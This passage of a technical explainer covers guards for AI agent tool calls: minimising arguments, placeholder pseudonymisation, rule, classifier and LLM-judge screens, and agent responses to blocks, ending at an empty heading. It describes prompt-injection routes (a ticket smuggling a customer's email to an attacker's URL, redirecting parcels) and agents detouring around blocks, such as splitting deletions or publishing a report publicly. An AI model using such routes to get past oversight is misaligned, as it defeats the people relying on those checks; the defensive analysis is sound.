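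In a more demanding test, they executed the rewritten calls from 20 scenarios on mock services and compared the results. Sixteen gave an equivalent result. The other four were all map requests that had lost an address the tool needed, because their schemas had no annotation marking the address as required. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 58 to 92%.

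The score also penalises a guard for keeping addresses that a map request needs, such as the user's destination. On map scenarios, the rules alone cut the privacy cost by 100%. With the optional language-model step, which classified the addresses as essential and kept them, the reduction fell to 80%.

On 50 external scenarios, the privacy cost fell by 89.1%, but only 60% of the scenarios kept valid arguments. Li and Xu explain that the external definitions of necessary data didn't always match the schemas. A company that installs such a guard is in a similar position, because other people wrote most of its tools, so the 60% is probably a better guide to a first deployment than the earlier 100%.

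ToolMinimize also rewrites some calls that don't need it. On 20 harmless scenarios, it detected sensitive data in four and rewrote two (10%). The sample is small, but if the rate held, a guard handling 1,000 harmless calls a day would alter 100 of them. Many of those changes might be trivial, but a developer can find out only by looking at what the tools did.

### The comparison with blocking

Li and Xu compared ToolMinimize with several other guards on 60 scenarios. The results seem to favour rewriting overwhelmingly:

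| Method | Average privacy cost | Scenarios "completed" |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 11.68 | 100% |
| Strict blocking | 0.47 | 3% |
| Relaxed blocking | 3.97 | 37% |
| Personal-data filter | 4.29 | 100% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

The strict guard blocked every call that carried an identifier, a health detail or a financial detail to an outside company. Since 97% of the scenarios contained such data, the experiment's design limited it to completing the remaining 3%. The relaxed guard let identifiers through and blocked only health and financial data.

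Li and Xu call the strict guard PrivacyChecker, after a method from *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), but the original method doesn't block whole calls. It prompts the agent to list each flow of information (who would send what, about whom, to whom), judge whether it is appropriate, and leave out or blur anything that isn't. On 493 test cases with GPT-4o, it reduced the share that leaked sensitive data from 33.06% to 8.32%, while the helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. This is closer to rewriting than to blocking, and it reduced helpfulness far less than the strict guard's results would suggest.

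A second baseline has a similar problem. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that checks an agent's behaviour against privacy policies and blocks operations on certain sensitive data. Li and Xu say they re-implemented its blocking mode, but they label its row in their results as detection, and the row is identical to the one for no guard, so it isn't evidence of how well blocking works.

The way completion is counted also favours rewriting. A rewritten call counts as complete if its arguments are valid, even if the user gets the wrong directions. A blocked call counts as a failure, even though an agent that received a clear error might try again. GuardianAgentBench and MENTOR return a correction to the agent, but none of the blocking guards in the comparison did. In the weather example, the model could probably have written a suitable call itself after receiving the message "send only the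 city".

The experiment shows that blocking every call with sensitive data is impractical when nearly all calls contain some, but it doesn't show that rewriting works better than a selective guard that explains its refusals.

### Invented values that pass the schema

Of the four operations, substitution is the most likely to turn a valid call into a wrong action. Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to send Dana her invoice, and the guard replaces the address in the `to` argument of `send_email` with an invented one, such as `user@example.com`. The call would still pass a check that `to` is present and has the right format. The service accepts it and tries to deliver the invoice to the invented address. Dana receives nothing, and the agent may report that it has sent the invoice.

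The operation carries this risk, but Li and Xu report no redirected messages in their tests, and their rules send email fields to review. A developer who extends the method to new tools, or relies on the generic rule, has to make sure that no destination or selector receives an invented value.

Substitution is useful when a tool requires data that it doesn't use for the task. For example, a courier's price calculator might require an email address before it shows a price. An invented address protects Dana's privacy and doesn't affect the price. But the developer needs to know what else the courier does with the address. If the courier sends the quote by email, nobody at the shop will see it. If the courier keeps one account per email address, the quotes for all the shop's customers will end up in the same account.

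Generalising an argument can also leave a call that is valid but no longer serves the user, as Li and Xu acknowledge for event locations. Similarly, titling a calendar entry "Appointment" hides from the calendar company that it is a couples-counselling session, but a user with three appointments that week may not be able to tell which one it is.

### When a rewrite fails

If ToolMinimize fails to rewrite a call, by default it blocks the call and returns an error. A developer can instead set it to forward the original call and log the incident, or to forward the original call and flag it for the user to confirm.

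Forwarding the original call discloses the data, but the call acts on the record that the model chose. This can be the better option when the call goes to the company's own customer database, because the extra disclosure is small and a failed task may do more harm. For an outside service, blocking or asking is usually safer. A developer who chooses to ask should confirm that the call waits for an answer, because a flag raised while the call is already running comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

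All three settings depend on the guard detecting that the rewrite failed. If the guard removes the destination from a map request and classifies the result as valid, it sends the call as usual.

Fu and Fu's guard, also called ArguShield, asks the user about individual values without waiting for a rewrite to fail. It checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this tool should receive it. It then keeps the value, withholds it or asks the user, but never invents a replacement. With this guard, the models released 9% of the values they should have held back on standard tasks and 6% on high-risk ones. About 97% of tasks succeeded when a simulated user approved every request, and about 93% when the simulated user refused every request. We don't know how real users would respond. Of the remaining errors, 43% were values withheld wrongly, 39% were needless questions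 and 18% were wrongful releases. Withholding a value also leaves a gap in the call, so selectors need the same exemption here as in ToolMinimize.

### Annotating a schema

Most of ToolMinimize's mistakes about what a tool needs occur because the tool's schema doesn't specify it. A standard schema marks each argument as required or optional, but a weather tool and a map tool may both require a `location`, even though the first needs a city and the second needs an exact address. Li and Xu propose an annotation called `minimum_necessary`, and estimate that adding it takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool. Without it, ToolMinimize treats required arguments as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. But its rules for particular types of tool still change the contents of required arguments, so this fallback didn't keep the map tool's addresses intact.

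The courier's price calculator could carry an annotation like this one. The notation is only an illustration:

```json
{
  "name": "get_shipping_price",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "destination": { "type": "string" },
      "weight_kg": { "type": "number" },
      "notes": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["destination", "weight_kg"]
  },
  "minimum_necessary": {
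    "destination": "city",
    "weight_kg": "exact"
  }
}
```

If the agent sends "Dana Reyes, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds" as the destination and mentions her recent operation in the notes, the guard can shorten the destination to "Leeds" and drop the notes. The courier's booking tool needs a different annotation, because a driver must have the street address to deliver a parcel.

An author should therefore annotate arguments separately for each tool, rather than use one list of sensitive data for all tools. Hu and colleagues do this with a grid that has private facts as rows and tools as columns. In their healthcare example, a patient's phone number may go to the registration and notification tools but not to the payment tool, while the type of insurance may go only to the payment tool. The annotation should also state how precise the argument must be. Selectors and destinations should nearly always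 be marked "exact", so the guard either leaves them unchanged or blocks the call.

A company that annotates its own tool could mark every argument as necessary to get more data, so ToolMinimize flags any schema that does this. Some honest tools will trigger the same warning, such as the shop's `find_customer`, which needs its only argument. The Model Context Protocol treats a tool's descriptions of its own behaviour as hints that client software must distrust by default, according to a March 2026 blog post by its maintainers. A proposal for annotations about sensitive data was still a draft then. Until a standard exists, the company that runs the agent is better off keeping its own annotations for outside tools and reviewing them whenever a schema changes.

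Tool authors can avoid much of this work by requesting less data. OpenAI's submission guidelines for plugins advise against "just in case" fields and broad profile data. Its developer documentation also says tools should rely on the coarse location the system supplies rather than request addresses or GPS coordinates. If a weather tool's only location argument is `city`, the model has less reason to send a hospital's address.

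## Placeholders for personal data, and restoring them before the call

Removing personal data from a tool call's arguments protects it from the company that runs the tool, but the company that runs the model has already read it. Reversible pseudonymisation protects the data from the model company too. A guard replaces each personal value with a placeholder before the model reads the text, and restores the real value only when a tool needs it. Restoring a value changes the tool call just before it runs, so it carries the same risks as any other rewriting.

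### One support request, there and back

A member of staff types: "Dana Reyes (dana.reyes@example.com) has moved to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds. Please correct her record and email her to confirm." A detector, usually a mix of text patterns and a small model that recognises names, finds three personal values. The guard replaces them, so the language model reads:

```text
[PERSON_1] ([EMAIL_1]) has moved to [ADDRESS_1].
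Please correct her record and email her to confirm.
```

The guard keeps a table of placeholders and their real values, often called a vault, on the shop's own server, where the model can't access it. The model writes three calls, and the guard fills in the real values before each one runs.

| The model writes | The tool receives |
|---|---|
| `find_customer(email: "[EMAIL_1]")` | `email: "dana.reyes@example.com"` |
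| `update_customer(customer_id: "C-4417", changes: {shipping_address: "[ADDRESS_1]"})` | `shipping_address: "14 Mill Lane, Leeds"` |
| `send_email(to: "[EMAIL_1]", body: "Dear [PERSON_1], ...")` | `to: "dana.reyes@example.com"`, `body: "Dear Dana Reyes, ..."` |

The first call returns Dana's name, email address, phone number and ID. Before the model reads that result, the guard replaces the personal data again. It reuses the placeholders for the name and email address, and creates `[PHONE_1]` for the phone number. It leaves the ID, C-4417, unchanged because it identifies nobody outside the shop. When the model reports that it has updated `[PERSON_1]`'s record, the guard restores Dana's name before the member of staff sees the message.

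Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes the same arrangement for copying contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. In that example, the model writes a short program to copy the rows, which removes one source of error because the model doesn't have to reproduce each placeholder itself.

Placeholders protect only the personal data that the detector finds. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, ran five existing open tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English. The best tool for each language left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. Documents held 26 to 30 such values on average, and missing one was enough for a document to count towards these percentages. Beskorovainyi's own engine left at least one visible in 0.3% of the Russian documents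 and 0.2% of the English ones, but Beskorovainyi developed it using documents from the same generator.

### What to put in place of the value

Personal data can be replaced with an irreversible mask, a numbered placeholder, a realistic surrogate (an invented value of the same type), or an encrypted value. Format-preserving encryption uses a secret key to scramble a number's digits while keeping its length and punctuation. The same key restores the original number, so the guard doesn't need a table matching replacements to original values.

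| Replacement | Example | Do two people stay distinct? | Does it pass the tool's format check? | Is a failed restoration visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mask | `{EMAIL}` | No | No | Restoration is impossible; a checked field gives an error |
| Numbered placeholder | `[EMAIL_1]` | Yes, if the guard links each mention to the right person | No | Yes in a checked field; elsewhere only to someone who reads the text |
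| Realistic surrogate | `lena.hart@example.net` | Yes, if the guard never reuses one | Usually | Rarely |
| Format-preserving encryption | `5820 917 3364` for `0113 496 0182` | Yes, under one key | Layout yes; check digits and area codes often not | Only if a stricter check rejects the number |

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) combines surrogates with encryption. It encrypts phone numbers, card numbers, US social security numbers and full dates. For names, places, organisations and email addresses, it uses a secret key to pick an invented value from a list, and picks again if that value already stands for something else. On 10,000 documents, no two original values shared a surrogate. Prεεmpt, an earlier system, reused 875 surrogates across different names and could restore only 72.9% of the names it replaced.

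Elmahallawy and colleagues also found that 77.3% of their system's replacements were valid for their type, compared with 0.6% for Rescriber, which uses placeholders. A high rate is a drawback for tool calls, because an unrestored surrogate can pass a format check. Only 8.5% of encrypted card numbers and 13.3% of encrypted phone numbers were valid, probably because the encryption ignores check digits and area codes.

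Encrypted record numbers are even riskier. Suppose the shop uses six-digit order numbers, and 600,000 of the million possible numbers belong to real orders. If a guard encrypts an order number as another six-digit number and fails to restore it, the call has about a 60% chance of reaching somebody else's order, whereas the placeholder `[ORDER_1]` would match no order.

Dates are a special case because models calculate with them. If Dana has 30 days to return a parcel, a model can't calculate the deadline from `[DATE_1]`. It can add 30 days to an encrypted date, but decrypting the result gives an unrelated date. Elmahallawy and colleagues therefore also offer a method that shifts every date in a document by the same secret number of days. Subtracting that number from the model's answer gives the right deadline. They tested both methods on 97 documents. After restoration, 97.9% of the dates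 the model had calculated were correct with shifting, and none were with encryption. The guard also has to shift today's date before giving it to the model, or the model will confuse past and future.

Numbered placeholders are the safer default for calls that change records or send data. But a free-text field such as `shipping_address` accepts `[ADDRESS_1]` as a valid value, so the guard needs its own final check that rejects any call still containing a placeholder.

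### How often placeholders came back

Beskorovainyi tested how reliably placeholders could be turned back into the original data, using 190 documents per language. Two open models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, each wrote a summary and a reply letter for every document, which gave 380 answers per model in each language. The target was to restore at least 99% of the placeholders in those answers.

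In English, only one placeholder failed across 760 answers. The models had altered 65 placeholders, and the engine restored them all. In Russian, the worse model's success rate was 98.9% for all placeholders, too close to the target to tell whether it was met, and 94.6% for names, which was below the target. Russian names change their endings depending on their grammatical role, and the engine often chose the wrong form, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". A wrong ending is a minor error in a letter, but it can make a search fail when the name is used as a selector. A guard should therefore insert a name into a tool call exactly as it appears in the record.

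The scoring counted a value as restored if it appeared anywhere in the finished text, so an answer that swapped two people's addresses could still get full marks. In a tool call, the same swap would update the wrong customer. The engine had also stored 30 of 1,027 Russian names incorrectly. Comparing restored names with the stored ones can't reveal such errors, and Beskorovainyi found them only by checking the stored names against the original documents.

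Elmahallawy and colleagues sent 500 prompts to three small models. Their system restored every surrogate that a model repeated, but the models repeated only 42%, 49% and 80% of the surrogates. With Rescriber's placeholders the figures were 48%, 43% and 69%, so neither format was consistently repeated more often. These rates are weak evidence about agents, because a model answering a question may have no reason to repeat a phone number, while a tool call is useless without its selector or destination.

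Privacy was again limited by how well the system detected personal data. The model still received 2.9% of personal values in a test on 1,000 documents from one collection, and 27.0% in a test on 664 requests from another.

Neither study executed tool calls. Beskorovainyi scored summaries and letters, and Elmahallawy and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover tool calls. Both studies show how replacing personal data with placeholders and then restoring it can go wrong, but not how often an agent would act on the wrong record.

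### Where the round trip breaks

A guard can miss a placeholder that the model has altered. In Beskorovainyi's tests, one tool's placeholders were tags that ended in a slash, and a model left the slash out of all 29 tags in one answer. The tool's own parser, the code that looks for tags, restored none of them, while a more tolerant parser restored all 29. A guard can safely accept tags with missing brackets or slashes, but it should never guess the original if a tag's type or number has changed.

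Models also write placeholders that the engine never issued. In the Russian answers, one model wrote 85 of these and the other wrote none. Many of the saved examples were `[ORG_2]`, in replies to certificates that didn't name a second organisation. A guard can block a call that contains an unknown placeholder. But if the model writes `[EMAIL_2]` instead of `[EMAIL_1]`, and both exist, the guard restores another customer's address and the call looks correct.

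Random identifiers make miscopied tags easier to catch. A tag ending in six random letters and digits has about two billion possible endings, so a miscopied one will almost certainly match nothing. Random identifiers don't help if the model accurately copies the wrong tag.

Some models drop the placeholder and describe the value instead. With one tool's standard instructions, a model used no placeholder tags in 25 of 40 answers. In a tool call, this could produce a `to` argument of "the customer's email address", which no parser can turn back into the real address.

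A detector can also give one person two tags. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, the software doesn't recognise "Sarah" and "Ms. Chen" as the same woman, so the agent treats her as two people and might create a second record for her. Tool results can cause the same problem. Hidet's *mcp-pvp*, an open-source package for the Model Context Protocol, replaces personal data in results before the model reads them, but in its example an email address comes back under a new tag. The model can't tell from the tags that it is the same address.

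Giving two people the same tag is worse than giving one person two tags. An early version of Beskorovainyi's engine merged people with the same surname, so a landlord and a tenant became one party. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice it. The current version gives an ambiguous mention its own tag. This is also the right choice for tool calls, since a duplicate record is easier to repair than a change to the wrong person's record.

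The mapping can disappear between turns. Elmahallawy and colleagues erase theirs at the end of a session, and mcp-pvp ends its session when the client disconnects. If a colleague reopens Dana's conversation the next morning, the history still contains `[EMAIL_1]`, but the mapping is gone. The task stops if the guard rejects the unknown tag. But if the new session has restarted its numbering, `[EMAIL_1]` may now stand for another customer's address, and Dana's confirmation would go to that customer.

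Encryption hides the same fault, because any string of digits decrypts to another string of the same length. Decrypting an old number with a new key gives a plausible wrong number and no error. The guard should keep the mapping or the key for as long as the conversation history lasts, and should also keep a list of the values it has issued.

### Which arguments get the real value

`send_email` needs Dana's real address, but a web search doesn't. If the guard restored every placeholder for every tool, it would give the search company the data it had kept from the model's company.

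Restoring placeholders everywhere would also help an attacker. Suppose a support ticket contains a hidden instruction to open a web page at the attacker's site and add the customer's email address to the link. The model has never seen the address, but it can write a link ending in `[EMAIL_1]`. The guard then replaces the placeholder with the real address, and the call sends it to the attacker, even though pseudonymisation kept it from the model.

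PIIGhost, another open-source package, lets users choose whether tools receive real values, the default, or placeholders, according to its *Tool-call strategies* page. An example elsewhere in the documentation shows why that choice is too coarse. The model writes a person's tag in the `to` argument of an email tool, and the guard replaces it with "Patrick", which isn't an email address.

The decision has to depend on the argument as well as the tool. A guard should restore a placeholder only when all of these conditions hold:

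- The guard issued that exact placeholder in this conversation.
- The argument needs the real value, and needs a value of that type.
- Whoever receives the argument may have that person's data.

For the shop, with a web search added, the conditions give these rules:

| Argument | What the guard restores |
|---|---|
| `email` in `find_customer` | Email addresses |
| `changes` in `update_customer` | The type of value that each field holds |
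| `filter` in `delete_records` | Values of the type that each condition compares |
| `to` in `send_email` | Email addresses of permitted recipients |
| `body` in `send_email` | The recipient's own name and details |
| `query` in `web_search` | Nothing |

If a placeholder fails any condition, the guard should block the call and return an error that names the argument. This applies even to a web search, where leaving the placeholder in the query would do no harm but would produce useless results. After an error, the model can search again without the personal detail.

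Hidet's mcp-pvp implements much of this. It restores a value only if a policy allows that type of data for that tool, and the policy can also specify the argument. The example policy allows email addresses in the `to` argument. Each restoration also needs a signed, time-limited permission for one placeholder, one tool and one argument.

Checking a placeholder's type doesn't establish who the recipient is. If a ticket contains the attacker's address, the detector replaces that too, perhaps with `[EMAIL_2]`. This is a genuine placeholder of the right type, so a guard that checks only the first two conditions will restore it in `to`. Any check on the recipient has to read the real address, because the placeholder doesn't show whose address it is.

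### LangChain and Amazon Bedrock

Two widely used products mask personal data, but neither currently restores the original values before the call as a standard option. *PIIMiddleware*, in the agent framework LangChain, can block, redact, partly mask or hash email addresses, card numbers and a few other types of data. By default it checks only what users type and replaces an email address with `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`, which breaks Dana's lookup. A hash, a code computed from the value, would keep two customers distinct, but `find_customer` couldn't search for it.

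Developers can also turn on checks of the model's output. LangChain then redacts tool-call arguments in the copies it streams to a screen or another program, but this doesn't change the agent's internal state. A separate function handles that state. In the code that Supermodel Tools reproduces, this function rewrites the text of the model's message but copies its tool calls unchanged. It does nothing if the message has no text, which is common when a model only writes a call. Someone watching the stream could therefore see a masked address in a call that ran with the real one. The code may have changed since, so developers should test the installed version.

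LangChain's older *piiRedactionMiddleware*, now deprecated, replaced a social security number with a tag such as `[REDACTED_SSN_abc123]` and restored the number before the tool ran. In its examples, developers can choose which patterns to redact, but none of the examples limits restoration to particular tools.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has a filter that can block a message or replace personal data in it with a label such as `{EMAIL}`. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* states that the filter doesn't evaluate the arguments a model writes for a tool, the results that the application returns to the model, or the tool definitions. So if a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the file will contain the address.

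If the filter masks the prompt, it still breaks Dana's lookup, as LangChain's default does. But the filter also returns a record called a trace to the application, and the trace contains the original value. AWS says the value is included so that the application can use it. A developer could build a vault from the trace, but would have to number the labels, because Bedrock gives every email address the same label.

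## Screening calls and blocking them

To prevent a mass deletion or a fraudulent payment, a guard needs a screen, a procedure that decides which calls to stop. A screen can be a set of fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge. These three types miss different calls because they use different information.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system with a small language for such rules. In a simplified version of its notation, a policy for Dana's change of address might be:

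```text
allow find_customer    when { email == "dana.reyes@example.com" }
allow update_customer  when { customer_id match "C-[0-9]+" }
allow send_email       when { to == "dana.reyes@example.com" }
```

Progent applies any `forbid` rules first, then the `allow` rules, and blocks every call that no rule covers. This policy has no rule for `delete_records`, so the agent can't use that tool, whatever instructions a ticket contains. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

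Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's words and revises it as results arrive. Once `find_customer` returns C-4417, the model can propose tightening the second rule to `customer_id == "C-4417"`. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically when

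A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A rule update that would allow any additional call needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed it. The tightened rule would block a call to update C-4471. But the solver checks only that the new rule allows no additional calls. If the lookup had returned the wrong customer, a rule restricting the agent to the wrong ID would still pass.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility about the same, even though the test setup approved every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to 0%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

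A fixed rule can't detect when a permitted call is harmful. The policy above lets the agent write any address to Dana's record, so a hidden instruction in a ticket could redirect her parcels to a thief. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks on the text an agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which independently assesses Progent, adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

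Software also makes mistakes when writing these rules. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into rules. One draft rule blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The same deadlock appeared in 4 of 53 draft rules for a retail agent.

A rule that checks only the call also can't determine whether Dana has confirmed a change or whether an order is hers. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives its rules the current state of the database and a log of earlier events. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the guard stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 572 lacked authority, such as the customer's confirmation, and 411 skipped an earlier step, such as looking up the record. Agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade when running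 without the guard, and none with it.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples to score a text. The guard writes the call out as text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, as in this invented case:

```text
send_email to=j.carter@example.net body="Record: Dana Reyes, 14 Mill Lane..."
score = 0.94     block if score > 0.90
```

A classifier can catch a bad call whose exact wording nobody foresaw, but it needs training examples that resemble the calls it will score. *Parallax* (2026) put 50 legitimate actions through a guard in its strictest configuration, which blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained on injected instructions rather than tool calls. It labelled ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so a higher threshold would not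 have helped.

A classifier can also pass a harmful request because the wording is normal. *Execution Rails* (Oza, 2026), a tutorial from a security vendor, describes a fraudulent invoice that asks the recipient to update the supplier's bank details. A safety classifier rates it safe because real suppliers write the same thing. A fixed rule that forbids the agent from changing bank details stops the call however convincing the invoice is. A classifier that reads only the text of a call also can't distinguish C-4417 from C-4471, because nothing in the text shows which one is Dana's.

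*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared how well a trained classifier, RoBERTa-large, and a general language model, Claude Haiku, chose the permissions each task needed. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku in 11%, but Haiku granted more unnecessary, risky permissions.

### A language model as judge

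A judge is a general language model that reads the conversation and the proposed call and follows instructions written in ordinary language. For the shop, they might be:

```text
Below are the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
Did the user authorise the last call, on this record and with this effect?
A call that merely serves the user's goal is not authorised by it.
Treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised.
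Answer ALLOW or BLOCK and give the reason in one sentence.
```

These instructions adapt the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the screen in the company's coding agent. In one incident it describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was well formed and could have been legitimate. A screen has to compare it with the request to detect that the user never identified that job, which might have belonged to someone else.

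Anthropic gives its judge the user's messages and the tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the judge into approving a call, and it removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions. The judge therefore can't tell whether the agent got an ID from a lookup or made it up. In Dana's case, the user's message contains neither C-4417 nor C-4471, so the judge has no reason to pass one and block the other. A fixed rule can tell them apart by comparing the ID in the call with the lookup's result.

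When Anthropic gave the judge explanations and tool results as well as the tool calls, the judge did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. A screen catches 90% of the harmful calls and also flags 2% of the harmless ones.

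| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful calls | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless calls | 198 | 9,702 |

The screen blocks 288 calls, and only 90 of those blocks, or 31%, are right. In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, r the share of harmful calls the screen catches, and f the share of harmless calls it flags, the share of correct blocks is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If only 10 of the 10,000 calls are harmful, about 4% of the same screen's blocks are correct. With 100 harmful calls, catching all of them would raise that share only from 31% to 34%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%.

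False flags also accumulate over a task. If a task takes 30 harmless calls and the errors are independent, a 2% false-flag rate gives a 45% chance of at least one wrong block.

Anthropic's screen has two stages because of this trade-off. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the calls that the quick check flags. The company measured both error rates:

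| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one call in every hundred were harmful, and the miss rates were those for real overreaching actions, about 10% of the first stage's blocks would be right, compared with 68% for both stages together. However, using both stages raises the miss rate, which can only be roughly estimated from 52 actions (95% confidence interval about 9 to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

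People may catch fewer dangerous commands than an automated screen does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them. In a separate test with attacks that Apollo Research designed, auto mode missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved the screen.

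Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of an outside study of 128 scenarios, which had far worse results. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the others. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without going through the judge, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among actions that did reach it. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, so its rates don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest that a judge is much less reliable when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch.

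### What products do on a match

NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, describes a detector that searches a model's output for patterns of malicious SQL, Python and web code. When it finds a match, the `reject` setting replaces the output with a refusal, while `omit` removes the matching text and returns the rest. NVIDIA recommends `reject` for production and calls it the safest action.

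Omitting is riskier because what remains may still be a working command. Suppose an agent writes this query:

```sql
DELETE FROM notes WHERE customer_id = 'C-4417' OR 1=1
```

Since `1=1` is always true, the query deletes every customer's notes. If a filter removes only `OR 1=1`, the correct query remains. If it removes everything from `WHERE` onwards, the remaining query, `DELETE FROM notes`, still deletes every customer's notes but no longer contains anything that looks like an attack. Removing text can also create forbidden text. For example, taking `DROP` out of `DRDROPOP TABLE notes` leaves `DROP TABLE notes`.

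Python has the same problem. This script copies a folder of orders and then deletes the original:

```python
subprocess.run(["cp", "-r", "orders", "backup"], check=True)
shutil.rmtree("orders")
```

A rule against starting other programs would match only the first line. Without that line, the script deletes the orders and keeps no copy. It would be safer if the removal broke the syntax, because Python would report an error and run nothing. I invented these patterns to show the risk, and NeMo's default rules may match different text.

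LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and many companies' models. Its *Tool Permission Guardrail* allows or denies tools by name and offers `block` and `rewrite` for a denied one. In the example, which denies a weather tool, `block` sends the application an error that names the tool. With `rewrite`, the application receives an ordinary reply, without a tool call, stating that the model can't fetch live weather because it lacks internet access. This option changes the reply rather than repairing the call's arguments, and the stated reason could lead a developer to look for the wrong fault.

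In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check on a tool's input can skip the call and return a message to the model, or throw an exception that stops the whole run. Returning a message works well when the agent could correct its mistake. The exception is better when the check detects a possible injection, because if the run continued, the attacker's text would still be in the conversation and could influence the next call. Developers can also make the run pause until a person approves or rejects the call. According to OpenAI's documentation, the input checks don't cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files, so the most powerful tools need another guard.

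In Strands, AWS's toolkit, a check can cancel a call before it runs and return a message the developer writes. The sample code returns only a notice that a safety guardrail blocked the request. An agent that receives it can't tell which argument was wrong or whether a corrected call would be allowed.

### What the agent does next

After a block, an agent may stop, ask the user, correct the call or look for another way to do the same thing. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks while the operating system limited network access, files and privileges. Under the strictest limits, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16 to 167%. Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks were impossible under those limits. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out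 of time or produced a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early. The agents had not been told about the limits and saw only ordinary system errors.

Explaining why a call was blocked helps the agent a little. Sankar and colleagues tested five models with a bare denial and with one that named the violated rule and gave a hint. The explanation cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same call less often. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

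Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct a denied call without the model. For 88 of 252 denials caused by an argument's value, their search found a similar call that the policy allowed. But a permitted call may not be the one the user wanted. When a model tried to request payment of a phone bill that wasn't yet overdue, the search returned a call for the customer's overdue bill instead. Because this repair changes the selector, the guard should only suggest it and never run it silently. The agents in the experiment didn't receive the repairs, so we don't know whether the repairs would have helped.

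An agent can cause the same harm by another route. If the shop's guard blocks any deletion of more than 100 records, an agent that wants to delete 3,000 can make 30 calls that delete 100 each. To prevent this, the guard has to count deletions across the session. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may use another scanner, or it may upload the file without a scan. In a similar case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

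Anthropic therefore limits how many times an agent can be blocked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent making only harmless calls would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 calls, compared with about 1,000 at a rate of 2%. A long-running agent could make 1,000 calls in a session.

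A corrected call may also need new consent from the user. In an airline example from *NOMOS*, a user confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent retried without asking. The guard blocked the retry. Asking again can matter even when the two calls are nearly identical, because the agent might change the payment card while fixing the format, and the user would not have approved that booking.

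### What a refusal message should contain

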